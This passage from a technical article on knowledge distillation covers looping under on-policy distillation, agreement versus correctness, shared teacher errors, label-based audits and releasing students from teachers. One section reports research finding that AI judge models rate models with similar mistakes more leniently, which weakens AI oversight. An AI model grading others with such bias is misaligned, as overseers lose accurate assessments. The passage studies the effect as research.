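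If the student chose a token with probability 0.4 and the teacher gives it only 0.02, the score is $\ln(0.05) \approx -3$. If both models give it 0.99, the score is zero and the token has no effect. Averaged over the student's choices, the score is minus the reverse KL divergence, so this procedure reduces the student's disagreement with the teacher on text the student produces. A student trained only on the teacher's text would get no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu et al., 2026) lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the recent open models trained with this method.

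The weakness is in step 2, where the teacher predicts the next token after text the student has already written, rather than grading the answer as a whole. Language models tend to continue whatever pattern they are given. If the student has already written the same paragraph ten times, both models assign a high probability to an eleventh copy. Their disagreement is then close to zero, although the answer is useless. Yu and colleagues call this degenerate agreement.

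### Loops that the teacher continues

Yu and colleagues studied the effect with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model not yet trained to follow instructions, as the student. The student trained for one pass over about 17,000 mathematics problems. On a fixed set of prompts, the share of its answers containing repetitive loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% afterwards. In one of these answers, the student kept writing "You are a helpful assistant." The two models' most likely tokens agreed at every position in that answer, and the median KL divergence was 0.0004.

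To test whether repetition itself lowers the disagreement, the team took loops the student had produced and varied the number of copies. Sixteen repetitions reduced the KL divergence by a factor of 63, and the teacher's predictions also became more certain.

In another test, the researchers cut off the student's answers 200 tokens after a loop began and had the teacher write the next 256 tokens. They counted the loop as continued if at least 80% of the eight-token sequences in the teacher's text had already occurred near the end of the student's. The teacher continued the loop in 93% of cases, so training the student to match it would have done little to discourage looping.

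Loops can also ruin a response that begins with the correct answer. One student, asked for a system's resonant frequency, correctly found 2, then invented and answered 149 more problems until it reached the length limit. The grader marked the response wrong because its last answer was not the one requested.

### Training on disagreements

Agreement can be uninformative, so Yu and colleagues trained on disagreements instead. When they applied the ordinary score only to the 60% of tokens where the models agreed most, the student's accuracy barely changed, at 7.2%. When they used only the 20% of tokens that the student most overrated, accuracy rose to 14.6%, although the answers became even longer.

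Their full method, TIDE, treats two kinds of disagreement separately. Where the student overrates a token, the ordinary score can become extremely negative, and in standard training the most negative 1% of tokens supplied nearly half of the gradient. TIDE replaces the score $a = \ln(p/q)$ with

$$h(a) = 2\big(e^{a/2} - 1\big)$$

which is close to $a$ for small disagreements but never falls below −2. For the token with a score of −3, the new value is about −1.6.

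When the student underrates a token, it rarely writes that token, so the token rarely receives a score. If the teacher gives a token probability 0.9 and the student gives it 0.0002, the score would be 8.4, but its average contribution is only $0.0002 \times 8.4 \approx 0.002$. TIDE therefore trains the student directly on the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, at the 20% of positions where the student covers them worst.

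The next table gives average results on nine mathematics benchmarks. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct final answers and uses no teacher.

| Training | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Answers without a final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 13,465 | 57% |
| On-policy distillation | 6.9% | 22,395 | 65.5% |
| GRPO | 16.3% | 5,261 | 17.1% |
| TIDE | 20.3% | 7,294 | 5.4% |

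Ordinary on-policy distillation neither raised nor lowered average accuracy here, even though the teacher scored 36.6%, and it made unfinished answers more common. The teacher can't correct a loop that it would continue itself, so TIDE presumably works mainly by keeping students from entering loops. With a second pair of models, whose predictions were more alike from the start, ordinary distillation already reached 45.7%, and TIDE reached only 46.7%.

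### Stopping when disagreement stays low

*Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (Xin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary loss but stops the student's answer early. Its method, KAT, averages the KL divergence over a sliding window of 64 tokens. KAT bases its threshold on the lowest window averages in recent answers, because disagreement shrinks as the student improves. If four windows in a row fall below the threshold, generation stops, and the student trains only on the text before the first of those windows.

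The experiments used the same teacher with two students and compared KAT with stopping at a random point. Accuracy is averaged over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Student | Full answers | Random stopping | KAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 19.0% | 19.7% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 41.6% | 40.6% | 42.0% |

The accuracy gains are small, and random stopping achieved about two thirds of the gain for the smaller student. The reductions in answer length and training time are much clearer. Training answers were 60% shorter on average, and training the smaller student took 5.2 GPU-hours instead of 12.3.

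Persistent agreement isn't always a bad sign, because both models may be following a correct solution. Xin and colleagues argue that text after the start of a low-disagreement stretch is less useful on average. When they put the discarded text back into training, accuracy on one benchmark fell. They also report that more than 60% of answers contained such a stretch, but this is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because they identified the stretches with KAT's own threshold. In their main experiments, they set that threshold so that 70% of recent answers had at least one window below it.

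The two studies got very different results with the same teacher, student and training problems. On MATH-500, ordinary on-policy distillation raised the smaller student's accuracy from 20.6% to 41.6% in Xin and colleagues' experiment, but only from 23.8% to 26.5% in Yu and colleagues'. One difference is that Xin and colleagues compared the models' probabilities for 64 likely tokens at each position, while Yu and colleagues scored only the token the student had written. Whether or not this explains the gap, the method does not always cause severe looping.

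Tiapkin and colleagues' student models did not have this problem with their own answers. They had first learned from the oracle, and their tasks mostly required short outputs, so they probably gave the teacher fewer unusual partial answers to continue.

### Does agreement predict a correct answer?

Loops are an extreme case, but agreement with the teacher can be a poor guide to correctness even among a student's ordinary answers. *On-Policy Transition Distillation* (You, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen3-4B student on-policy and selected questions that the student sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. For these questions, it compared the student's average disagreement with the teacher on right and wrong answers. After 50 training updates, disagreement was lower for the wrong answers on all four benchmarks, by 19% to 47%.

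Part of the difference could come from answer length. The measure is an average over tokens, so a long wrong answer full of predictable text would show little disagreement. Even so, choosing whichever of several answers to a question has the highest agreement would tend to favour wrong ones.

The results were different in the models' middle layers. You et al. converted these layers' features into token probabilities and measured how the probabilities changed from one layer to a later one. They divided the eight answers to each of 60 mathematics questions into four groups, according to how closely these changes matched the teacher's. The share of correct answers was 38.4% in the group with the poorest match and 54.1% in the group with the best.

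Also training the student to match these changes raised its average score on mathematics and coding from 33.8% to 34.7% and reduced final-layer disagreement by 12.7% on a shared set of texts. Of the two students, the one that agreed more with the teacher was also more accurate, even though agreement within one student's output was higher on wrong answers.

### Correcting single disagreements

If the teacher is better than the student, replacing the student's tokens with the teacher's should help. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested how many replacements are needed, using Qwen3-1.7B as the student and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher. The two models' most likely tokens differed at about 14% of positions.

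The team took 40 failed answers to ten problems that the teacher always solved and the student never did. At each of 5,901 points where the two models disagreed, they replaced the student's token with the teacher's and let the student finish. The student then reached a correct answer 11.3% of the time, compared with 9.9% when it rewrote the rest from the same point without the teacher's token, so a single correction rescued very few answers. Letting the teacher write everything from that point on raised the success rate by about 80 percentage points.

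Repeated corrections were far more effective. On 200 randomly chosen problems, the student alone was right 28.4% of the time. With about 408 corrections per answer, covering roughly 90% of the disagreements, it reached 74.5%, close to the teacher's 76.9%. With about 25 corrections per answer, accuracy was 18 points higher when they were made at the positions with the highest KL divergence than at random positions.

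Corrections can lower accuracy where the teacher is weaker than the student. On problems that the student could solve but the teacher couldn't, they lowered accuracy from 31.2% to 18.8%. The drop was only two out of 16 answers, so it doesn't show how common this is.

These experiments changed the text but not the student's weights. Li and colleagues also tracked the student during on-policy distillation. By the end, it agreed with the teacher in 35.5% of the places where they had originally disagreed, but new disagreements had appeared elsewhere, equal to 12.9% of the original number. In several pairs of models, agreement kept rising while accuracy stagnated or fell.

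One possible reason is that the student can write the most likely token less often while still agreeing with the teacher on which token that is. In the Llama and Gemma pairs, the probability of the shared top token fell during training. Suppose an answer depends on ten steps and the student's top choice is right at each one. If the student gives each top choice a probability of 95%, it gets all ten steps right 60% of the time. At 80%, it does so only 11% of the time, although its top choices agree with the teacher's just as often.

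Large disagreements aren't all equally easy to learn from, either. In Wang, Lu and colleagues' (2026) *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable*, training brought the student closer to the teacher mainly where the teacher favoured tokens that were already plausible under the student's own predictions. Disagreements about other tokens predicted only half as much movement towards the teacher. TIDE did succeed in teaching students tokens they almost never write, but it trains on those tokens directly, while the ordinary loss that Wang and colleagues used hardly affects them. Wang and colleagues also measured closeness to the teacher, not correctness, so their results don't show which disagreements are worth learning from.

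### Distinguishing the causes

High agreement can accompany wrong answers for different reasons, and new training data helps with some of them but not others.

| Cause | What happens | Effect of new data |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error | The student learns a mistake that the teacher makes regularly, as classifiers do when they copy wrong answers | New teacher answers repeat the mistake |
| Overfitting to a sample of the teacher | The student learns peculiarities of a limited set of stored answers | New teacher answers help |
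| Unfamiliar input | The teacher assesses text or images that it handles badly | New data helps only if the teacher handles it well |

Having the teacher answer the original prompt can help separate a shared error from a problem with unfamiliar input. If the teacher makes the same mistake as the student, the error is shared. If it answers correctly but continues the student's loop when given the student's text, that text is the problem. With overfitting, the student fits the stored answers much better than it fits new ones from the same teacher.

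A remedy for one cause can make another worse. Replacing stored answers with the student's own text prevented teacher hacking in Tiapkin and colleagues' experiments, but in Yu and colleagues' experiments it gave the teacher loops to continue. A vision student that trains on a fixed collection of images can't change its teacher's input this way, but that input can still be unfamiliar if engineers choose images unlike those the teacher learned from.

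## How can inherited errors be found and reduced?

Unlabelled data can show where a student differs from its teacher, but not which of them is right. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that this holds even with unlimited unlabelled data. They construct two worlds with identical inputs, teachers and students but different true answers, where the right decision in one world is wrong in the other.

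### Two worlds that look the same

In their example, an input consists of three fair coin flips, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equal to +1 or −1. Two teachers give the outputs

$$t_1 = 2u + z + v, \qquad t_2 = -2u + z - v$$

The student is a linear model that can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. With unlimited data, it learns its teacher's projection, which is the teacher's output without the $v$ term. The student of teacher 1 therefore learns $s_1 = 2u + z$, and the student of teacher 2 learns $s_2 = -2u + z$.

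The true value is $\tfrac12 u + v$ in world A and $-\tfrac12 u - v$ in world B. In world A, teacher 1's error is $1.5u + z$. Because the coins are independent, its mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients, $2.25 + 1 = 3.25$. Its student's error is $1.5u + z - v$, with a mean squared error of 4.25. In world B, the teacher's error is $2.5u + z + 2v$ and the student's is $2.5u + z + v$.

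| Mean squared error | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of teacher 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Teacher 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of teacher 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

Teacher 1's student is worse than its teacher by 1 in world A and better by 3 in world B. Without true labels, an engineer sees the same data in both worlds, so any rule for choosing between teacher 1 and its student will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

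The engineer could also train one student on a weighted average of the two teachers' outputs. The best weight on teacher 1 is 5/8 in world A and 3/8 in world B, and each gives an error of 2 in its own world. Equal weights give an error of 2.25 in both. No method without labels can guarantee an expected error below 2.25 in both worlds.

If the student in this example trained on true labels, its error would be 1 in both worlds, lower than either teacher's, so nothing is wrong with the student itself.

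### What a few true labels can settle

For a true function $f$, a teacher $t$ and its student $s$, the student's gain over the teacher is

$$\mathbb{E}(t-f)^2 - \mathbb{E}(s-f)^2 = \mathbb{E}\,t^2 - \mathbb{E}\,s^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f\,(t-s)\big]$$

Unlabelled data are enough to compute the first two terms on the right. Only the last term, a single number, depends on the truth. For teacher 1, the first two terms are 6 and 5 and the difference $t - s$ is $v$, so the gain is $1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[fv]$. The average of $fv$ is 1 in world A and −1 in world B, so the gains are −1 and 3, respectively.

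In this example, one noise-free label is enough to tell the two worlds apart, because the product $fv$ is always 0.5 or 1.5 in world A and −0.5 or −1.5 in world B.

Real labels are noisier and real gains are smaller, and both increase the number of labels needed to find out whether a student improves on its teacher. That number grows with the variance of the noise and with the inverse square of the gain, so detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many labels. When engineers ask this about many teachers at once, the number also depends on how different the questions are. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 to 110 labels were enough to answer all the questions correctly with 90% probability when the questions were duplicates, whether there were 2 or 256. When the questions were independent, the number needed rose from 175 for 2 questions to 749 for 256.

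Finding good weights for several teachers also takes fairly few labels. With $m$ teachers and $n$ labels, the expected excess error is at most $c(m-1)/n$, where $c$ is an upper limit on the average squared label for any input. This limit on the error is 0.04 with five teachers, 100 labels and $c = 1$, and it doesn't depend on how many features the student uses.

These figures are averages over all inputs, and a random sample can miss a rare kind of input. If pictures of garbage trucks at night make up 0.5% of the data, a random sample of 300 pictures has a 22% chance of containing none.

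The formulas assume squared error and a linear student, such as a probe on frozen features, and Li and Cai tested them only on synthetic data. The basic limitation applies to any kind of student, because changing the true answers without changing the inputs or the teachers leaves every unlabelled dataset unchanged.

When labels are scarce, they are better used to test the students than just to pick the most accurate teacher, because a student inherits only the errors it can represent. Suppose teacher A has an error of 2 in a direction the student can represent, and teacher B has an error of 1 in that direction and 3 in a direction the student can't. Teacher A is more accurate, with a squared error of 4 compared with 10 for B. But if the student can represent the truth, its own squared error is 4 after learning from A and only 1 after learning from B. In one of Li and Cai's simulations, the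 rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly across all directions, but only 0.34 when they had more structure.

### Several teachers with the same blind spots

Comparing several teachers can reveal errors without labels, but only errors that the teachers don't share. If two teachers output $f + e_1$ and $f + e_2$, where $f$ is the correct output and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are their errors, the difference is $e_1 - e_2$, so any error common to both cancels out.

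The same problem limits majority votes. Suppose there are two classes and every teacher is wrong on 20% of inputs. In the middle column of the next table, the teachers' errors are independent. In the last column, all the teachers are wrong together on 10% of inputs, such as trucks at night, and err independently on the rest.

| Teachers | Error of the vote, independent errors | Error of the vote, half of the errors shared |
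|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 10.0% |

With shared errors, going from 5 to 25 teachers removes only one percentage point.

Keeping only the labels on which all the teachers agree can increase the share of wrong labels if the teachers share errors. With three independent teachers, this filter keeps 52% of the labels and reduces the share of wrong ones from 10.4% under majority vote to 1.5%. When the teachers share half of their errors, it keeps 73% of the labels, and the share of wrong ones rises from 13.1% to 13.8%. The share rises because the filter keeps every shared mistake and removes disputed labels, most of which the majority had right.

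*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examines how often real models share mistakes. Some overlap is expected from accuracy alone. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, their agreement is halfway between 82% and 100%, which gives a score of 0.5. The paper's measure works the same way, but it also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

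Among 130 language models, each compared with models of similar accuracy from other developers, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty probably doesn't explain this, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. All of these models are from early 2025 or before, so the result may not hold for current ones.

Across 12 pairs of small teachers and larger students on 15 language tasks, students gained less from training when their mistakes already resembled the teacher's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student. The study doesn't establish that similarity causes the smaller gains.

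If another model grades the student, it may overlook errors that the two share. All nine models that Goel and colleagues used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjustment for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers of a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those of Llama-3.1-70B, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Guneet Kohli's 2026 paper, *Nine judges, two effective votes*, reports a similar result for panels of judges.

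### Using only some of the teacher's labels

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) used agreement to choose training labels for a student that grades reasoning. A language model reasons step by step to predict how switching off one gene affects another, and the student scores each step. Several weaker teachers first label the steps as right or wrong. Some judge the text, while others continue from a step several times and count how often they reach the known final answer.

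The team scored each step's reliability in two ways, by how far the teachers agreed on that step and by how far they agreed on the 20 most similar steps. About 62% of the labels scored high on both. The team then used the student to pick the best of eight answers about a cell type absent from its training data. A student trained only on the reliable labels reached an F1 score of about 64%, practically the same as one trained on all of them. Adding steps on which the teachers disagreed, but whose most similar steps they agreed on, improved the result.

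So more than a third of the labels were unnecessary. It is less clear whether the filter removes wrong labels, because no expert checked the individual steps. All the teachers were Qwen3 models, so any mistake they shared would have passed the filter.

Another approach is to ignore the teacher where the student is probably already right. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a student to estimate the probability that its own answer to a question is correct. If the estimate was above 80%, they used the student's answer as the training label. Otherwise they used the teacher's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. With a teacher of 1.8 billion weights and a student of 14 billion, this raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points on each of three language tasks, compared with using only the teacher's labels. Training on true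 labels would have added another 3 to 7 points.

Learning to make these estimates requires true labels, though they can come from another dataset. The team used labels from school science questions. In 89% of comparisons on a similar set, the student gave a higher estimate to a question it could answer than to one it couldn't. On mathematics word problems, it did so in only 48% of comparisons, slightly worse than guessing. A student with estimates that poor would often train on its own mistakes, as in self-training.

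### Refitting the teacher to the student's errors

The methods above choose among the teacher's outputs but don't correct them. Yamamoto and Wainwright change what the teacher is for. In their method, residual-as-teacher, the teacher learns to predict the student's errors instead of the answers. It uses labelled examples from one source, and unlabelled inputs of the kind on which the student will work:

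1. Compute the student's error on every labelled example, which for squared loss is its prediction minus the label.
2. Fit a teacher to these errors.
3. Use this teacher to estimate the student's error on every unlabelled input.
4. Subtract a fraction $\eta$ of the estimated error from the student's current output, and fit the student to the results.
5. Repeat until the student stops changing.

Suppose the teacher is a method that always shrinks what it learns by half, much as a strong penalty on large weights would, and the true value for some input is 10. In ordinary distillation, the teacher outputs 5 and the student learns 5, however much data there is. With residual-as-teacher and $\eta = 1$, a student that starts at 0 has an error of −10. The teacher estimates this error as −5, so the student moves to 5. The student's error is now −5, which the teacher estimates as −2.5, so the student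 moves to 7.5, then to 8.75 and on towards 10. The teacher is as biased as before, but the student still approaches the true value because the error being halved gets smaller at each step.

This works only if the teacher can detect the error. A teacher that cannot distinguish trucks from cars at night would estimate the same error for both, and the student would never learn the difference. Repeated corrections can also fit noise in the labels, so the student needs its own penalty to limit this.

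Yamamoto and Wainwright compare residual-as-teacher with direct matching in kernel ridge regression, which fits flexible curves and shrinks them towards zero. The teacher's shrinkage penalty is fixed, while the student's can be tuned. They prove that, on certain problems, direct matching keeps a constant worst-case error whatever the student's penalty, while the error of residual-as-teacher falls at the fastest rate any method could achieve with the same data. In one case, its squared error is proportional to $n^{-2/3}$, where $n$ is the number of labelled examples, so eight times as many examples reduce it to a quarter.

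Simulations showed the same pattern, including one with a neural network teacher that had only two hidden units. The researchers also tested this on ImageNette, which has about 13,000 photographs in ten easy classes. The labelled photographs were normal, but the student had to classify pixelated or warped ones. Both models used features from a pretrained network. The student was a linear classifier, and the teacher was a small network whose first layer had only 4 or 16 units, which forced it to discard information.

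Direct matching had a slightly lower loss under mild distortion, but residual-as-teacher did better as the distortion grew. For one of the two kinds of distortion, its advantage was much larger with the more biased 4-unit teacher, as the theory would suggest.

The method needs labels throughout, and its teacher doesn't stay fully frozen. Refitting the teacher in every round is easy for a small network but would take an enormous amount of compute for one with billions of weights. The method also can't be applied directly to students that match features, because there are no correct features to measure the error against.

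### Releasing the student partway

A teacher can stay frozen if the student stops using it once its limitations start to matter. This can be tested with image generators such as diffusion transformers, which learn to generate images by removing noise added to real ones. Sihyun Yu and colleagues speed up this training with representation alignment (REPA), which adds a second loss. This loss trains the features in one of the generator's middle layers, computed from the noisy image, to resemble those that a frozen DINOv2 computes from the clean image.

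Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REPA Works Until It Doesn't*, found that the teacher's loss helps early in training and gets in the way later. Suppose, for example, that the student's own loss pulls an output towards the right value, 5, while the teacher's loss pulls it towards 3 with half the strength. From a starting value of 0, both losses push the output upwards, so the student learns faster than it would alone. Between 3 and 5 they push in opposite directions, and the output settles at 4.33. If the teacher's loss is then switched off, the output moves on to 5.

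The team's method, HASTE, aligns attention as well as features. Attention determines which parts of a picture the network combines when it processes each patch. After a set number of steps, HASTE drops both alignment losses and trains only on noise removal. The table gives FID, which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better.

| Alignment with the teacher | After 200,000 steps | After 500,000 steps |
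|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 14.8 |
| Features (REPA) | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| Features and attention | 9.9 | 8.1 |
| Features and attention, stopped at 250,000 steps | – | 5.3 |

Matching the teacher more completely gave better results at 200,000 steps but worse results at 500,000, unless the alignment was stopped. The timing of the stop also matters. Stopping at 400,000 steps gave a score of 7.4, and with feature alignment alone, stopping as early as 100,000 steps made the generator worse. The size of the benefit from stopping is uncertain because the paper's results for 400,000 steps conflict. In a table, the run that never stopped alignment did better (5.5 against 7.3), but in a plot, stopping did better.

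The angle between the gradients of the two losses is a warning sign that needs no labels. For the last stages of noise removal, which produce fine detail, the gradients were slightly aligned early on (cosine about 0.07 after 100,000 steps), nearly perpendicular between 200,000 and 400,000 steps, and opposed after that. Wang and colleagues argue that this happens because DINOv2's features leave out fine detail. In support of this, blurring the teacher's input pictures hardly changed the early benefit, so the generator must have been learning mainly about overall structure.

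Releasing the model from its teacher early saved training time but did not clearly improve the final result. With guidance, a standard way of sharpening generated images, HASTE reached an FID of 1.42 after 500 passes through the data, and REPA reached it after 800.

The generator could keep training without its teacher because the noise-removal task compares its output with real pictures. A student that learns only from its teacher's outputs can't keep training once the teacher is removed.

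### An audit procedure

The results so far suggest the following checks for a student trained on a frozen teacher's outputs.

1. Collect true labels for a random sample of the inputs the student will handle, add extra examples of rare kinds, and set some labels aside for the end. As the coin-flip example shows, unlabelled data can't replace them. The sample can miss rare kinds that nobody thought to include, and it inherits any mistakes in the labels.

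2. Count the teacher's mistakes that the student corrects and the new mistakes it makes. Labels are most useful for this where teacher and student disagree, but finding shared mistakes also requires labels on some inputs where they agree. Small samples can mislead. Among 500 random inputs, 30 corrections and 20 new mistakes suggest a gain of 2 points, but the standard error is 1.4 points.

3. Train a control student without the teacher, or with a different one, and compare how many of the teacher's wrong answers each student repeats. The comparison misses errors that the control learns from another source, such as flawed data that all the models share.

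4. If the student matches features, use probes to test for every quantity the task depends on. This would reveal a gap like DINOv2's poor record of a cube's rotation. It won't reveal a planner that ignores information the features do contain, so a world model also needs tests on the actual task.

5. Compare the teacher with a second one from another developer, trained on different data, and have people label the inputs on which they disagree. This finds errors more cheaply than random sampling, but not the errors that both teachers make.

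6. During training, track accuracy on labelled examples as well as agreement with the teacher. If agreement rises while accuracy falls, fresh teacher answers may help, but not if the teacher itself is wrong. Tracking can't detect an error that the student has from the start and never loses.

7. To catch subliminal learning, test language models for unwanted traits even if the training data look clean, and compare the results with a control student whose teacher lacks the trait. The test covers only traits that somebody thinks of.

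8. After any repair, measure the student again with the labels set aside in the first step. Labels that helped to choose the repair tend to make it look better than it is. The final measurement applies only to the kinds of input in the sample, so it has to be repeated when those change.
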